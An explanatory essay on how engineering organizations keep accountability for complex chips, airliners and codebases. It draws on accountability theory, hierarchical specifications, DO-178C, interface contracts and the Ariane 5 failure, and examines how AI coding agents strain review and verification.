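# How engineering organizations keep accountability for systems no individual understands

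## What accountability means when no one understands the whole system

Accountability in engineering means that whoever approves a piece of work has to explain the approval to someone else, who can question the explanation and act on it. This is fairly simple for a footbridge, because one engineer can check every calculation, sign the drawings and defend them later. But thousands of people work on a computer chip, an airliner or a large software system, and none of them could explain all of it. Somebody still has to decide that the chip can go to the factory, that the aircraft can carry passengers or that new code can go out to users, and somebody has to answer for that decision if it turns out badly. AI systems now write a large share of new code, so the person who approves a change may be the first human to read it, or may not read it at all.

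### Accountability and its neighbors

The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the European Union, but its definition applies to engineering with little change. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who can be a person or an organization, and a forum, such as a boss, a court, an audit office or a professional body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a veto or bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if they never occur, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

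Suppose an engineer approves a change to a car's braking software. She is accountable to a safety board if it can ask her why she thought the change was safe, reject her answer and take away her right to approve changes. If she files a public report that nobody has to read, she has been transparent, which Bovens says helps accountability but does not replace it. He also distinguishes accountability from control. A manager who gives her detailed orders in advance controls her work, but the orders do not make her explain anything. Accountability concerns past actions, but it also affects what people do beforehand, since an engineer who expects questions will probably prepare answers.

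Responsibility is a looser term than accountability. It can mean a duty to do a job or moral blame for a result, and a person can deserve blame for a fault without having to answer to anyone. Legal liability is narrower and means that a court can make someone pay. A company can be liable and settle through its insurer without anyone inside it explaining what happened. People often confuse responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and focusing too much on who pays tends to draw attention away from who must explain.

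*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines two more terms that matter for large systems. Authority is the formal right to make a decision take effect, regardless of how well the holder understands it. Capacity is the ability, in the time available, to understand what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong, well enough to answer for it. Expertise alone does not give capacity. An expert engineer with four hundred changes to approve before Friday has the authority but not the time. Another may have the time but no access to the code or the test results.

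Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval on a code change shows that someone with authority approved it, but not what that person understood. The European Union's AI Act does require organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the competence and training to do it, as well as the authority. But Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification puts coding tools in the high-risk group.

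### Many hands and borrowed evidence

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when many officials contribute to it. Bovens describes how this happens in practice. Many people handle a decision, committee members inherit rules they did not write, and people move on before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. He calls the result an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". People who have worked on old software will recognize the description.

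Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing in the 1990s and added barriers to accountability specific to the field. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

Bovens lists four ways in which a forum can respond to the problem of many hands. It can hold the whole organization to account, as a regulator does when it fines a manufacturer. It can blame the chief executive and leave her to question her subordinates. It can pick any member and hold that person answerable for everything, which is quick and mostly unfair. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. Bovens thinks this last approach is the most morally adequate, but it requires the most work from the forum, which has to establish who did what. In engineering that depends on records made at the time, and much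 of the paperwork that engineers complain about exists so that individuals can be judged later.

The other difficulty, which records don't solve, is how anybody can honestly sign for work they have not checked. The philosopher John Hardwig gave what is still the clearest answer in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose A has done an analysis and has evidence that a wing will bear a certain load. B has not done the analysis, and perhaps could not follow it, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim. B's evidence concerns A's training and whether A really did the work. Hardwig argues that B's belief that the wing will bear the load is still rational. If people refused to depend on experts, they would have to fall back on the crude beliefs that one person can test alone.

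Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and about another 50 collecting data. Five groups then examined about 2.5 million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One participant said that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced, and even the few who drafted the text did not necessarily understand the whole procedure. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no member does.

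Hardwig argues that B's reasons for believing p depend on A's, in reply to the objection that a reliable expert's word is itself evidence and so B does have evidence for p. If another expert presents evidence against p, only A's analysis can be weighed against it, because B's trust in A adds no further evidence. In engineering, ten signatures that all rest on one engineer's analysis therefore have the weight of one analysis.

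Hardwig's chain also has to end with someone who examined the evidence, and each link needs good grounds for trust. A signer can answer for these things, including who did the analysis, how the signer knows the analyst was competent, and whether the schedule gave the analyst a reason to distort the result. Hardwig allows a layman to raise this last kind of challenge, about bias and pressure, even when they can't follow the technical argument.

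### A chip, an airliner and a codebase

AMD's MI455X, a processor for AI data centers, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 pieces of silicon that do the computing, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). A person who looked at one transistor per second, without sleeping, would need about ten thousand years to see them all. Designers write code that describes what the circuit should do, and software turns that description into transistors. In most modern chips that combine a whole system on one device, the company designs only 20 to 30% of this code itself and reuses or buys the rest as finished blocks. *The EDA Primer* also puts the growth in chip complexity at roughly 50% a year and the growth in design productivity at about 20%. At those rates, the gap between them doubles roughly every three years.

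The Boeing 787 has about 2.3 million parts by Boeing's count. Its avionics and onboard support systems need some 6.5 million lines of code, according to a 2009 IEEE Spectrum article by the engineer Robert Charette. One person could read all of that code in about a working year at a line per second, but understanding it also requires knowing the sensors, the hydraulics, the aerodynamics and what pilots do when an alarm sounds. Different companies built many of those systems, and no one could learn all of this in one career.

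Google keeps most of its software in a single repository. In 2016 two of its engineers, Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg, reported that it held about two billion lines of code as of January 2015 and that more than 25,000 developers worked in it. Our imaginary reader would need nearly 280 working years to read it all. She would also fall behind immediately, because about 15 million lines changed in a typical week in 2014, enough to occupy a hundred full-time readers. The repository is presumably much larger now.

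Even when no one understands the whole system, someone may be able to understand each decision, which is much easier. Much of engineering practice consists of dividing the work into decisions small enough for someone to answer for.

How much effort an organization puts into understanding a system before making a decision depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether it could be reversed. Mistakes in chips are expensive and hard to reverse. The factory prints circuits from a set of masks that costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced design, and making the wafers takes three to four months. The transistors can't be changed afterwards. Firmware can work around some flaws, but others force the company to pay for new masks and wait again. Wong and colleagues say the first version rarely goes into volume production, so companies plan for some errors, but they still spend up to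 70% of a project's effort looking for them before manufacture.

Aircraft software is easier to rewrite than silicon, but the maker cannot undo a crash by correcting the code afterward. A regulator has to approve the software as part of the aircraft before passengers fly, and significant changes need approval too.

Engineers at an online service change the code many times a day and can often restore the previous version within minutes, so they can check less beforehand and watch more closely afterwards. This works well for a broken button but badly for leaked passwords, because restoring yesterday's code does not make the passwords secret again.

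### Verification, sign-off and waivers

Three ordinary terms cover most of what happens between finishing a piece of work and releasing it.

Verification means checking that a design or program meets its specification, the document that states what it must do. Chip engineers do much of this by simulation. They run the design in software, feed it millions of random but legal inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. They can also use formal verification, in which a tool proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input or finds a case where it fails. Both methods check the design only against its specification, so a design that correctly implements a bad requirement will pass.

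Sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that work meets stated criteria and may go to the next stage. Chip engineers also use the word for the final technical checks on signal timing, power and manufacturing rules. Keeping the two meanings separate helps because software can run the checks, but someone has to decide what to do with the results.

Checks often find failures, and a waiver is a recorded decision to accept a specific one, with the reason. For example, a check may report that two wires on a chip are closer together than the rules allow. The engineer may argue that the spacing is harmless there, and someone authorized to grant exceptions may accept the argument and record it. A good waiver is perhaps the easiest kind of decision to question later, because someone knowingly set a rule aside and recorded why. In a bad waiver, the only reason given is an unsupported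 claim of "no impact".

### Code written by AI

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generates 75% of all new code at the company and that engineers approve it. The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The engineers' approval is relevant to accountability, but Pichai's statement doesn't include how long they spent reviewing the code or what they understood.

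EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautioned that Google does not represent the whole industry and that nobody has measured the share of AI-generated code across all companies. Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

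Coding agents are AI systems that plan, write, test and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. They started more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the March number. These figures imply that the total from people and agents more than doubled in half a year, while the number of people able to judge them surely did not.

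Chen and Stratton found some evidence of strain on reviewers in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which followed 300 million work events at 718 firms and used the different dates at which firms adopted AI tools to estimate the effects. Agents raised coding productivity, but part of the gain was held up in review, which took longer, with more comments from reviewers and a larger share of changes needing revision. The extra comments are mildly reassuring, because reviewers are evidently still reading the code. But their time becomes the scarce resource, and the easiest way for a firm to get more output is then to let them read less and approve changes they don't understand. The pressure could become severe. In his *Q2 2026 earnings call* remarks, Pichai described a Chrome team that was on track to finish two years of work in three months. If the same people had to review all that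 code in three months, they could give each change only an eighth of the attention.

Agents also make it harder to get an explanation for a change. Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue in *Agentic process evidence* that reviewers have always been able to ask the author of a change what they were thinking, but that no one is left to ask when an agent's session ends. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and they propose signed records of agents' sessions as the remedy. Their contrast is a little too sharp, since human authors quit and forget, and an organization can keep an agent's full transcript. But a transcript cannot face consequences, so in Bovens's terms the actor still has to be a person or an organization. This raises the worry about a "responsibility gap", where no human fairly qualifies for the blame, and about a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human takes it anyway.

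### Testing a decision for authority and capacity

Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a situation in which a decision has taken effect but no entity has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how common this is. Whether a vacuum exists also depends on what counts as an entity. If a team can count, as Hardwig's physicists suggest, a company might have both the authority and the capacity for a decision even if no single employee does. Even then, somebody has to be able to show the forum how the pieces fit together.

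The executive who releases a chip to the factory has the authority to do so but could not check the timing of a single signal, while the timing engineer who could check it has no right to release the chip. The executive therefore needs a substitute for the understanding she lacks. It might be the engineer's sign-off, the test results behind it, and her own reasons for trusting the people who produced them, all of which she can present to a forum and defend. She has no substitute if she can only say that the checks passed and that she had no time to ask what they covered.

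## Specifying a system level by level

An executive can rely on an engineer's sign-off only if the engineer could understand what she was approving. No one understands a whole airliner, so engineers have to divide it into pieces small enough for one person to understand, and the pieces must still combine to make an airliner. They do this with a hierarchical specification, which describes the system in levels, each a more detailed account of how to meet the one above.

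### Where to cut

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon explained why this works. He imagined a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to match one another. A person studying one room can therefore ignore the others at first, and later needs only one temperature reading from each. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. He suspected that complex systems lacking this structure would be largely beyond our understanding.

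Simon also told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption destroys only the one he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. In engineering, the interruption is often a changed requirement, which invalidates checks that people have already done.

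Engineers, unlike naturalists, can choose how to divide a system into parts. The computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways to do this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a small program that takes lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way and lists the results alphabetically. The obvious division follows the flowchart, with one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others, such as how the program stores text in memory.

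Both versions work, and the finished programs could be identical. But if someone changes how the program stores text, every module in the flowchart version has to change, because they all work directly on the same tables. In the other version, only the storage module changes. Parnas called his criterion information hiding, and advised designers to start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change. He also described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Only the person assigned a module has to know the decision it hides, because everyone else can rely on its specified behavior.

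The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Parnas admitted that he had required his own rotation module to return its results in a particular order that nobody needed, which ruled out some simpler designs.

### An aircraft requirement on its way down

Aircraft makers use two main documents for this work. ARP4754B, a guideline for developing aircraft and their systems, covers how to derive each system's requirements from those of the whole aircraft. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, applies once a requirement is assigned to software. The invented example below concerns ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after landing to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels.

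| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Aircraft function | Slow the aircraft on the runway after landing. |
| System requirement | Extend the ground spoilers within 1 second of touchdown. Never extend them in flight. |
| High-level software requirement | Command extension when the sensors on both main landing gears have reported weight for at least 200 milliseconds. |
| Low-level software requirement | Read both sensors every 10 milliseconds. Add 1 to a counter if both report weight, and otherwise reset it to 0. Command extension when the counter reaches 20. |
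| Code | A few lines that do this. |
| Tests | Keep both signals on and expect the command. Drop one signal after 150 milliseconds and expect no command. |

In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes high-level requirements as the software's intended behavior at its boundary with the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them.

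Each check involves only two neighboring levels. A reviewer who compares the two software requirements might notice that 20 readings taken 10 milliseconds apart span only 190 milliseconds, so the counter should go to 21. She can find this mistake without knowing anything about hydraulics or wings.

Traceability means keeping recorded links between the levels that engineers can follow in both directions. Following them down from a system requirement, an engineer can find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that all code must also trace up to low-level requirements, and those to the requirements above them, up to the system level. Tracing upward exposes code that no requirement calls for.

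A link is only a claim that two items belong together. The counter requirement would still link correctly to its parent if it contained the wrong number. *Explicate '78* (2018), by C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon, reconstructs the unstated argument behind DO-178C. It lists three things an applicant must show about high-level requirements for the least critical software the standard covers: that they are traceable, that they comply with the system requirements, and that they are accurate and consistent. Holloway and Graydon add that the standard never explains why these three are enough.

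### Requirements without a parent

Suppose the programmer worries that the wire to one sensor might break. The counter would then never start, and the spoilers would not deploy on landing. So she adds a requirement that if one sensor stops sending data, the software should rely on the other. This is a derived requirement because it does not come from any higher-level requirement.

The programmer's new rule is sensible, but it could be fatal. The safety analysts may have assumed that the spoilers would extend in flight only if two sensors gave a false signal at once. If each sensor does so with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per hour, independently of the other, the chance of both doing so in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Although the new rule reduces another danger, it raises the chance of the spoilers extending in flight to 1 in 100,000 when one sensor is silent, which is 100,000 times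 higher. The programmer probably has no way of knowing this, because the analysts' assumption isn't in her documents.

DO-178C therefore obliges software developers to give derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Holloway and Graydon treat this as essential to the standard's logic, since DO-178C contains no safety analysis and relies on a separate process for it. The safety assessors can then reject a derived requirement, change the system requirements or demand stricter work on the software. AFuzion's *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers* gives the same reason for the extra review: these requirements may not trace to any higher-level requirement.

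### From a chip's architecture to its layout

A chip is specified level by level in a similar way, but tools do much more of the checking. The architecture specification states what the chip does, such as what each processor instruction must compute. Designers then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines the value each storage element, or register, takes at every clock tick. A synthesis tool turns the RTL code into a network of logic gates, and another tool places the gates and draws the wires. The result is the layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory will print.

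Equivalence checking compares the RTL code with the gates. The tool pairs up the registers in the two versions. For each pair, the RTL code gives the next value as a function f(x), where x stands for the inputs and the current contents of the registers, and the gates give it as g(x). Two 64-bit numbers alone have 2^128 possible combinations, too many to try, so the tool uses formal verification either to prove that f(x) and g(x) are equal for every x or to find an x where they differ.

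Layout versus schematic is a comparable check at the lowest level. The tool reads the shapes in the layout, identifies the transistors and connections they form, and compares that circuit with the intended one. A missing wire or an accidental short circuit shows up as a mismatch.

Engineers still decide what the equivalence checker should ignore or assume. They may tell it to ignore a test mode or to assume that a certain signal is always off, and the proof is worthless if the instruction is wrong. The checker should share as little code as possible with the synthesis tool, because a bug in shared code could both create an error and hide it. But an approver can accept these two steps without understanding the gates, as long as she knows what the engineers told the tools to assume.

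The step from the architecture specification to the RTL code is harder. Tools can compare parts of the specification with the design where it is precise enough for a computer to run. Where it is written in prose, an engineer first has to write a reference model, which reflects her interpretation of it.

No tool can check the first step, from what people want to what the specification states, because a mechanical comparison needs two precise descriptions and an intention isn't precise. Writing the intention down only produces another specification, which somebody has to compare with the intention again. In the spoiler example, nobody defined "touchdown". An aircraft landing in a crosswind may put one wheel down well before the other, and the software will wait for both while the aircraft uses up runway. Every requirement below the system level is satisfied, but the aircraft still isn't slowing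 down properly. People have to catch this by reviewing the requirements, building prototypes or putting pilots in a simulator.

### Codebases without a full specification

Most large codebases have nothing like this chain. For a big change, an engineer typically writes a design document that describes the problem, the chosen approach and perhaps the rejected alternatives, and colleagues comment on it. Then the team writes the code and moves on. After that, the tests are the closest thing to a precise statement of what the software should do, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

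Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) give some evidence in *TestSuiteBench* of how much the documents leave out. They collected 165 open-source programs and found the developers' documentation too thin to write tests from, so they had an AI agent write fuller specifications from the programs' existing tests. On 30 programs with unusually extensive documentation, a coding agent's tests caught 4.0% of planted faults when it worked from the developers' documents and 25.5% when it worked from the fuller specifications.

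A team can tolerate missing specifications when it can ask the original author and undo a bad release within minutes. That is harder when an agent writes the code, and many developers have started to write specifications again. In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent agree on a written specification before the agent builds from it. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public repositories, almost all begun in 2025 or later. They interviewed 21 practitioners, read online discussions and analyzed 266 active repositories in detail.

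### How many levels, who may change them and when to stop

Every level takes time to write, review and keep up to date. A new one is worth adding when the gap between two neighboring levels is too large for a competent reader to compare them directly. How many levels are needed also depends on the stakes. In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the argument for the least critical software that DO-178C covers goes straight from high-level requirements to the finished program. For more critical software, the developer must also show that the low-level requirements are sound.

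Parnas's rule is largely meant to let the people who build a part change whatever it hides. Changing a requirement that others rely on needs the agreement of whoever is responsible for the level above, and everything linked to it at lower levels has to be reconsidered. Agarwal and colleagues note that checks can reveal a disagreement between specification and code but not which of them is wrong, so a person has to decide. It can be tempting to skip that decision and edit the requirement until it matches the code.

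A specification can stop when the next person could build from it without inventing any behavior that someone else would care about. Further detail mostly repeats the code and goes out of date when the code changes. Many specifications for agents go past this point. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of those in their sample contain implementation detail, and 75% of these name specifics such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Such names change whenever someone tidies up the code, even if the intended behavior stays the same. But developers had reason to include them, because agents often didn't know the company's internal systems.

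An out-of-date level is the most common sign of failure. Suppose a specification ends a user's session after 30 minutes, and someone later changes the code to 60 without editing the document. The next engineer or agent may mistake the change for a bug and set the code back to 30. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit (saved change). This suggests neglect but doesn't prove it, because some files are meant as historical records and renaming a file hides its earlier edits.

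Links made after the fact are harder to spot. A team facing an audit can connect finished code to plausible requirements in a week, and the resulting table will look complete. An auditor can detect this from the dates if all the links were added long after the code was written. Having no derived requirements may also be a sign, since programmers on a large project almost always have to decide something that no one above them thought of.

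Some properties belong to no single part. The one-second limit for the spoilers covers the sensors, software, wiring and hydraulics, so each team could allow a reasonable delay and the total could still come to 1.3 seconds. Power, heat and security raise the same problem because their effects cross the boundaries Simon described between parts. Somebody has to be responsible for the total, divide it into budgets and measure the assembled system. Somebody also has to read the documents as a whole, which is difficult when they are as fragmented as Boeing's were for MCAS, the flight-control function involved in the two 737 MAX crashes.

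### Agents that build from specifications

Coding agents can now meet most of a detailed specification, but an approver has to sign for all of it. In the Egashira study, programs that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote from the specifications passed 92.7% of the reference tests. On 47 game-development tasks in *GameASG-Bench* (2026), the same model passed 93.2% of one class of checks on average but met every requirement on only 26 tasks. This gap is roughly what we should expect, because an agent that has a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements meets all of them only 54% of the time.

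Changes to large existing systems are harder. *LoLBench* (2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on proposals of about 5,000 words each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in the company's own coding tool, resolved 14% of the tasks. Newer models have come out since and will probably do better.

Giving agents smaller pieces might help, as it does with people, but this depends on the model. In *TensorBench* (2026), Codex 5.5's success rate fell from 66% on the second-longest quarter of tasks, ranked by length of description, to 38% on the longest quarter, while Claude 4.7's rose from 58% to 74%. Even if agents stop needing small pieces, the people who sign for the work will still need them.

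According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), agents also fill gaps in a specification with their own assumptions and struggle to recognize that information is missing. In DO-178C terms, these assumptions are unreported derived requirements. A team can tell its agent to list every behavior it chose without being asked, and send the list to the safety analysts. But the agent can't list gaps it didn't notice, so someone else has to check which requirement, if any, each behavior in the code came from.

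Language models could do some of that tracing with human help. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports that its method finds about 60 to 70% of the true links between requirements and other documents, which its developers consider too few for use without human oversight. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a system that validated links between automotive requirements with 98.87% accuracy, but judging a proposed link is presumably easier than finding every link that exists. Missing links also do more harm than false ones, since an analyst can throw out a false link but won't know to look for a missing one. Researchers often can't count the missing links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested models on links between project goals or issues and chat discussions, and could not measure how many the models missed because no complete list of the true links existed.

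### When one model writes the specification, the code and the tests

Linking every requirement to a test gives little assurance if the tests are weak. Egashira and colleagues planted an average of 74 faults per program, each of which broke one requirement, and asked agents to write tests from the specification alone. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that caught 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%, although the programs it wrote passed nearly all the reference tests.

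Most of the agents' tests were correct but incomplete. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, and the planted fault made the program ignore the second. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested the command with only one file, so its tests passed. Combining the tests of three models raised the share of faults caught from 54% to only 59%. The planted faults may not resemble the ones programmers make in practice, but the agents had an easier job than usual because the specifications were far more detailed than those most teams write.

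Tests can also be stricter than the specification. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four agents to build checks from written specifications, and none produced faithful checks on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. When checks raised false alarms, it was because they asserted more than the specification required.

A model's tests catch fewer faults if the model has already seen its own faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write solutions to short Python tasks and kept the faulty ones, favoring faults that were hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote later in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone caught about 25%. Both sets of tests ran at least 95% of the lines of code on average, so a manager who looked only at line coverage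 would have seen no difference. Most of the models were small and the tasks were much simpler than real projects, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains how this can happen without any cheating. If the builder misreads the specification, its code and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. A second agent helps only if it doesn't inherit the misreading, for instance from the first agent's code or notes. Two copies of one model may still make the same mistake because they share their training. The paper leaves open whether separate sessions are enough or whether the tester must be a different model.

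Neither arrangement helps if the misreading is already in the specification. An agent that takes "touchdown" to mean both wheels can write that into the high-level requirement, build it correctly, test it thoroughly, and link the requirement, code and tests to each other. A different model that receives this requirement will test for both wheels too. Somebody who knows how pilots land in a crosswind has to read the requirement to find the mistake.

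In practice, such a reader is often missing. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or left the review to other agents, and nearly all participants verified code mainly with agent-written tests. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions a correct result must meet, even when agents produce everything else. This takes much less work than reading all the code, but the reviewer has to know what the system is for.

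## Writing interface contracts between parts

A reviewer who knows how pilots land can correct the definition of "touchdown", but she probably can't check the sensors, software and hydraulics that have to act on it. The teams that build those parts don't read each other's work either. They rely on interface contracts, which state what a part's builders may assume about its surroundings and what the part must do if those assumptions hold. If the contract is good enough, another team can use the part without looking inside it, and an investigator can later work out which side broke the contract.

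### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, popularized the idea that one piece of software calls another under a contract. Meyer (1992) offered it in *Applying "Design by Contract"* as a way to make software more reliable, by which he meant both correct and robust. Eiffel's documentation, *Design by Contract (tm), Assertions and Exceptions*, compares it to a telephone account. The customer has to pay the bill and the company has to provide working telephone service to customers who have paid, so each side's obligation is the other side's benefit.

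In a program, a precondition is what the caller must ensure is true before the call. A postcondition is what the called part must deliver if the precondition held. An invariant is a condition every operation must preserve, for example that an account's balance equals its deposits minus its withdrawals.

Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract* uses a square-root function as an example. The precondition is that the input x is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals x. These conditions establish in advance who is responsible for an error. A programmer who passes in -4 has made a mistake and can't complain about the answer. If she passes in 9 and gets 5, whoever wrote the function has to explain why.

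Even this tiny contract has two defects. It allows the function to return -3 for 9, which most callers would not expect. It is also too strict, because computers store most square roots only approximately. The stored root of 2, multiplied by itself, is slightly more than 2, so a good function would break its contract.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who design systems of hardware and software often write a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of assumptions and G the set of guarantees. According to *Pacti* (2023), which describes a tool for analyzing such contracts, a component implements its contract if it satisfies G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. If the surroundings violate A, the contract allows the component to do anything.

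A replacement part must therefore assume no more than the old part and guarantee no less. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes this as having weaker assumptions and stronger promises. The rule works because wherever the old part's assumptions hold, the new part's assumptions hold too. The new part then keeps its own guarantees, which include everything the old part guaranteed.

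Putting two parts together requires a different check, and projects can easily miss it. Suppose two teams build parts of the ground-spoiler system, which has to raise the panels within 1 second of touchdown:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor unit | A supply of 22 to 30 volts | A new reading at least every 25 milliseconds |
| Control software | A new reading at least every 10 milliseconds | A command to the spoilers within 210 milliseconds of touchdown |

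The software waits for 21 consecutive readings that show weight on the wheels before raising the panels. If readings arrive every 10 milliseconds, the first comes at most 10 milliseconds after touchdown and the other 20 take 200 more. The panels then need 600 milliseconds to rise, so they are up at most 810 milliseconds after touchdown.

The sensor unit's contract, however, allows it 25 milliseconds per reading. The 21 readings can then take 525 milliseconds, and the panels are up after 1.125 seconds, which is too late. The sensor unit has still met its contract, and so has the software, whose guarantee applies only if readings arrive every 10 milliseconds. Each team could test its part thoroughly, get perfect results and sign for it honestly.

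Someone has to check that the sensor unit's guarantee implies the software's assumption. This only requires comparing 25 with 10, so the person checking doesn't need to understand either part. But the comparison belongs to neither team's part, so the organization has to make someone responsible for it, as it does for the one-second total.

### Three industries' contracts

Chip designers can write much of a contract in a form that a simulator enforces. The blocks on a chip exchange data over shared protocols such as AXI, from the chip designer Arm. In AXI, a sender raises a "valid" signal when it has data to offer, and the receiver raises a "ready" signal when it can take the data. The transfer happens on a clock tick when both signals are high. Until then, the sender must keep "valid" high and leave the data alone. An engineer can write this as an assertion, a rule that the simulator checks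 at every clock tick:

`valid && !ready |=> valid && $stable(data)`

Under AXI, if the sender has offered data and the receiver hasn't taken it, the sender must keep offering the same data on the next tick. The sender's team guarantees this rule and the receiver's team assumes it, so each can test its block separately against the same text. AXI also forbids the sender to wait for the receiver's "ready" signal before raising its own "valid" signal, because the receiver is allowed to wait for "valid", and if both waited, the chip would hang.

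An assertion catches only violations that occur in simulation. If no test makes the receiver slow, the assertion above has nothing to check and always passes. Engineers therefore also measure how often the tests trigger each assertion.

Aerospace companies use interface control documents to specify how two organizations' equipment connects, including connectors, voltages, message formats, units and timing. Both organizations approve the document, and neither should change it alone. Much of it is prose and tables, so it works only if people read it and test their equipment against it.

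Changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, must not break programs that users already run. If an update stops a program from working, Linus Torvalds and the other maintainers generally treat this as a bug in the kernel, even if the program relied on behavior the documentation didn't guarantee. The rule doesn't cover interfaces inside the kernel, which developers can change freely because they can find and fix all the kernel code that uses them.

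Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, helps explain the Linux rule. Wright observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each behavior that users can see, whatever the contract promises. For instance, a library may return a list in no guaranteed order, but if the order happens to be alphabetical for years, some program will rely on it. The designers of the Go programming language made one such order vary at random so that programmers couldn't rely on it.

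The replacement rule can also fail because of Hyrum's law. Suppose the sensor supplier fixes the spoiler problem with a unit that delivers a reading exactly every 10 milliseconds, and later replaces it with one that delivers a reading every 5. The newer unit guarantees more, so it is allowed under the rule. But the software counts 21 readings to make sure the wheels have carried weight for 200 milliseconds, and those readings now span only 100, so a brief bounce could raise the spoilers. The programmer had written down a maximum time between readings but had left out the minimum that the software also needed.

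### Ariane 5 and an unwritten assumption

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its orientation and movement. The project had reused this unit from Ariane 4 with practically the same software.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier so that an Ariane 4 countdown could resume quickly after a late hold, and it was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature. The project kept it anyway, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

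The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause errors in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed the three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was wrong for the horizontal value on Ariane 5, which picked up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight than Ariane 4 did.

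About 37 seconds after the flight sequence began, the value became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, assuming that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup can take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

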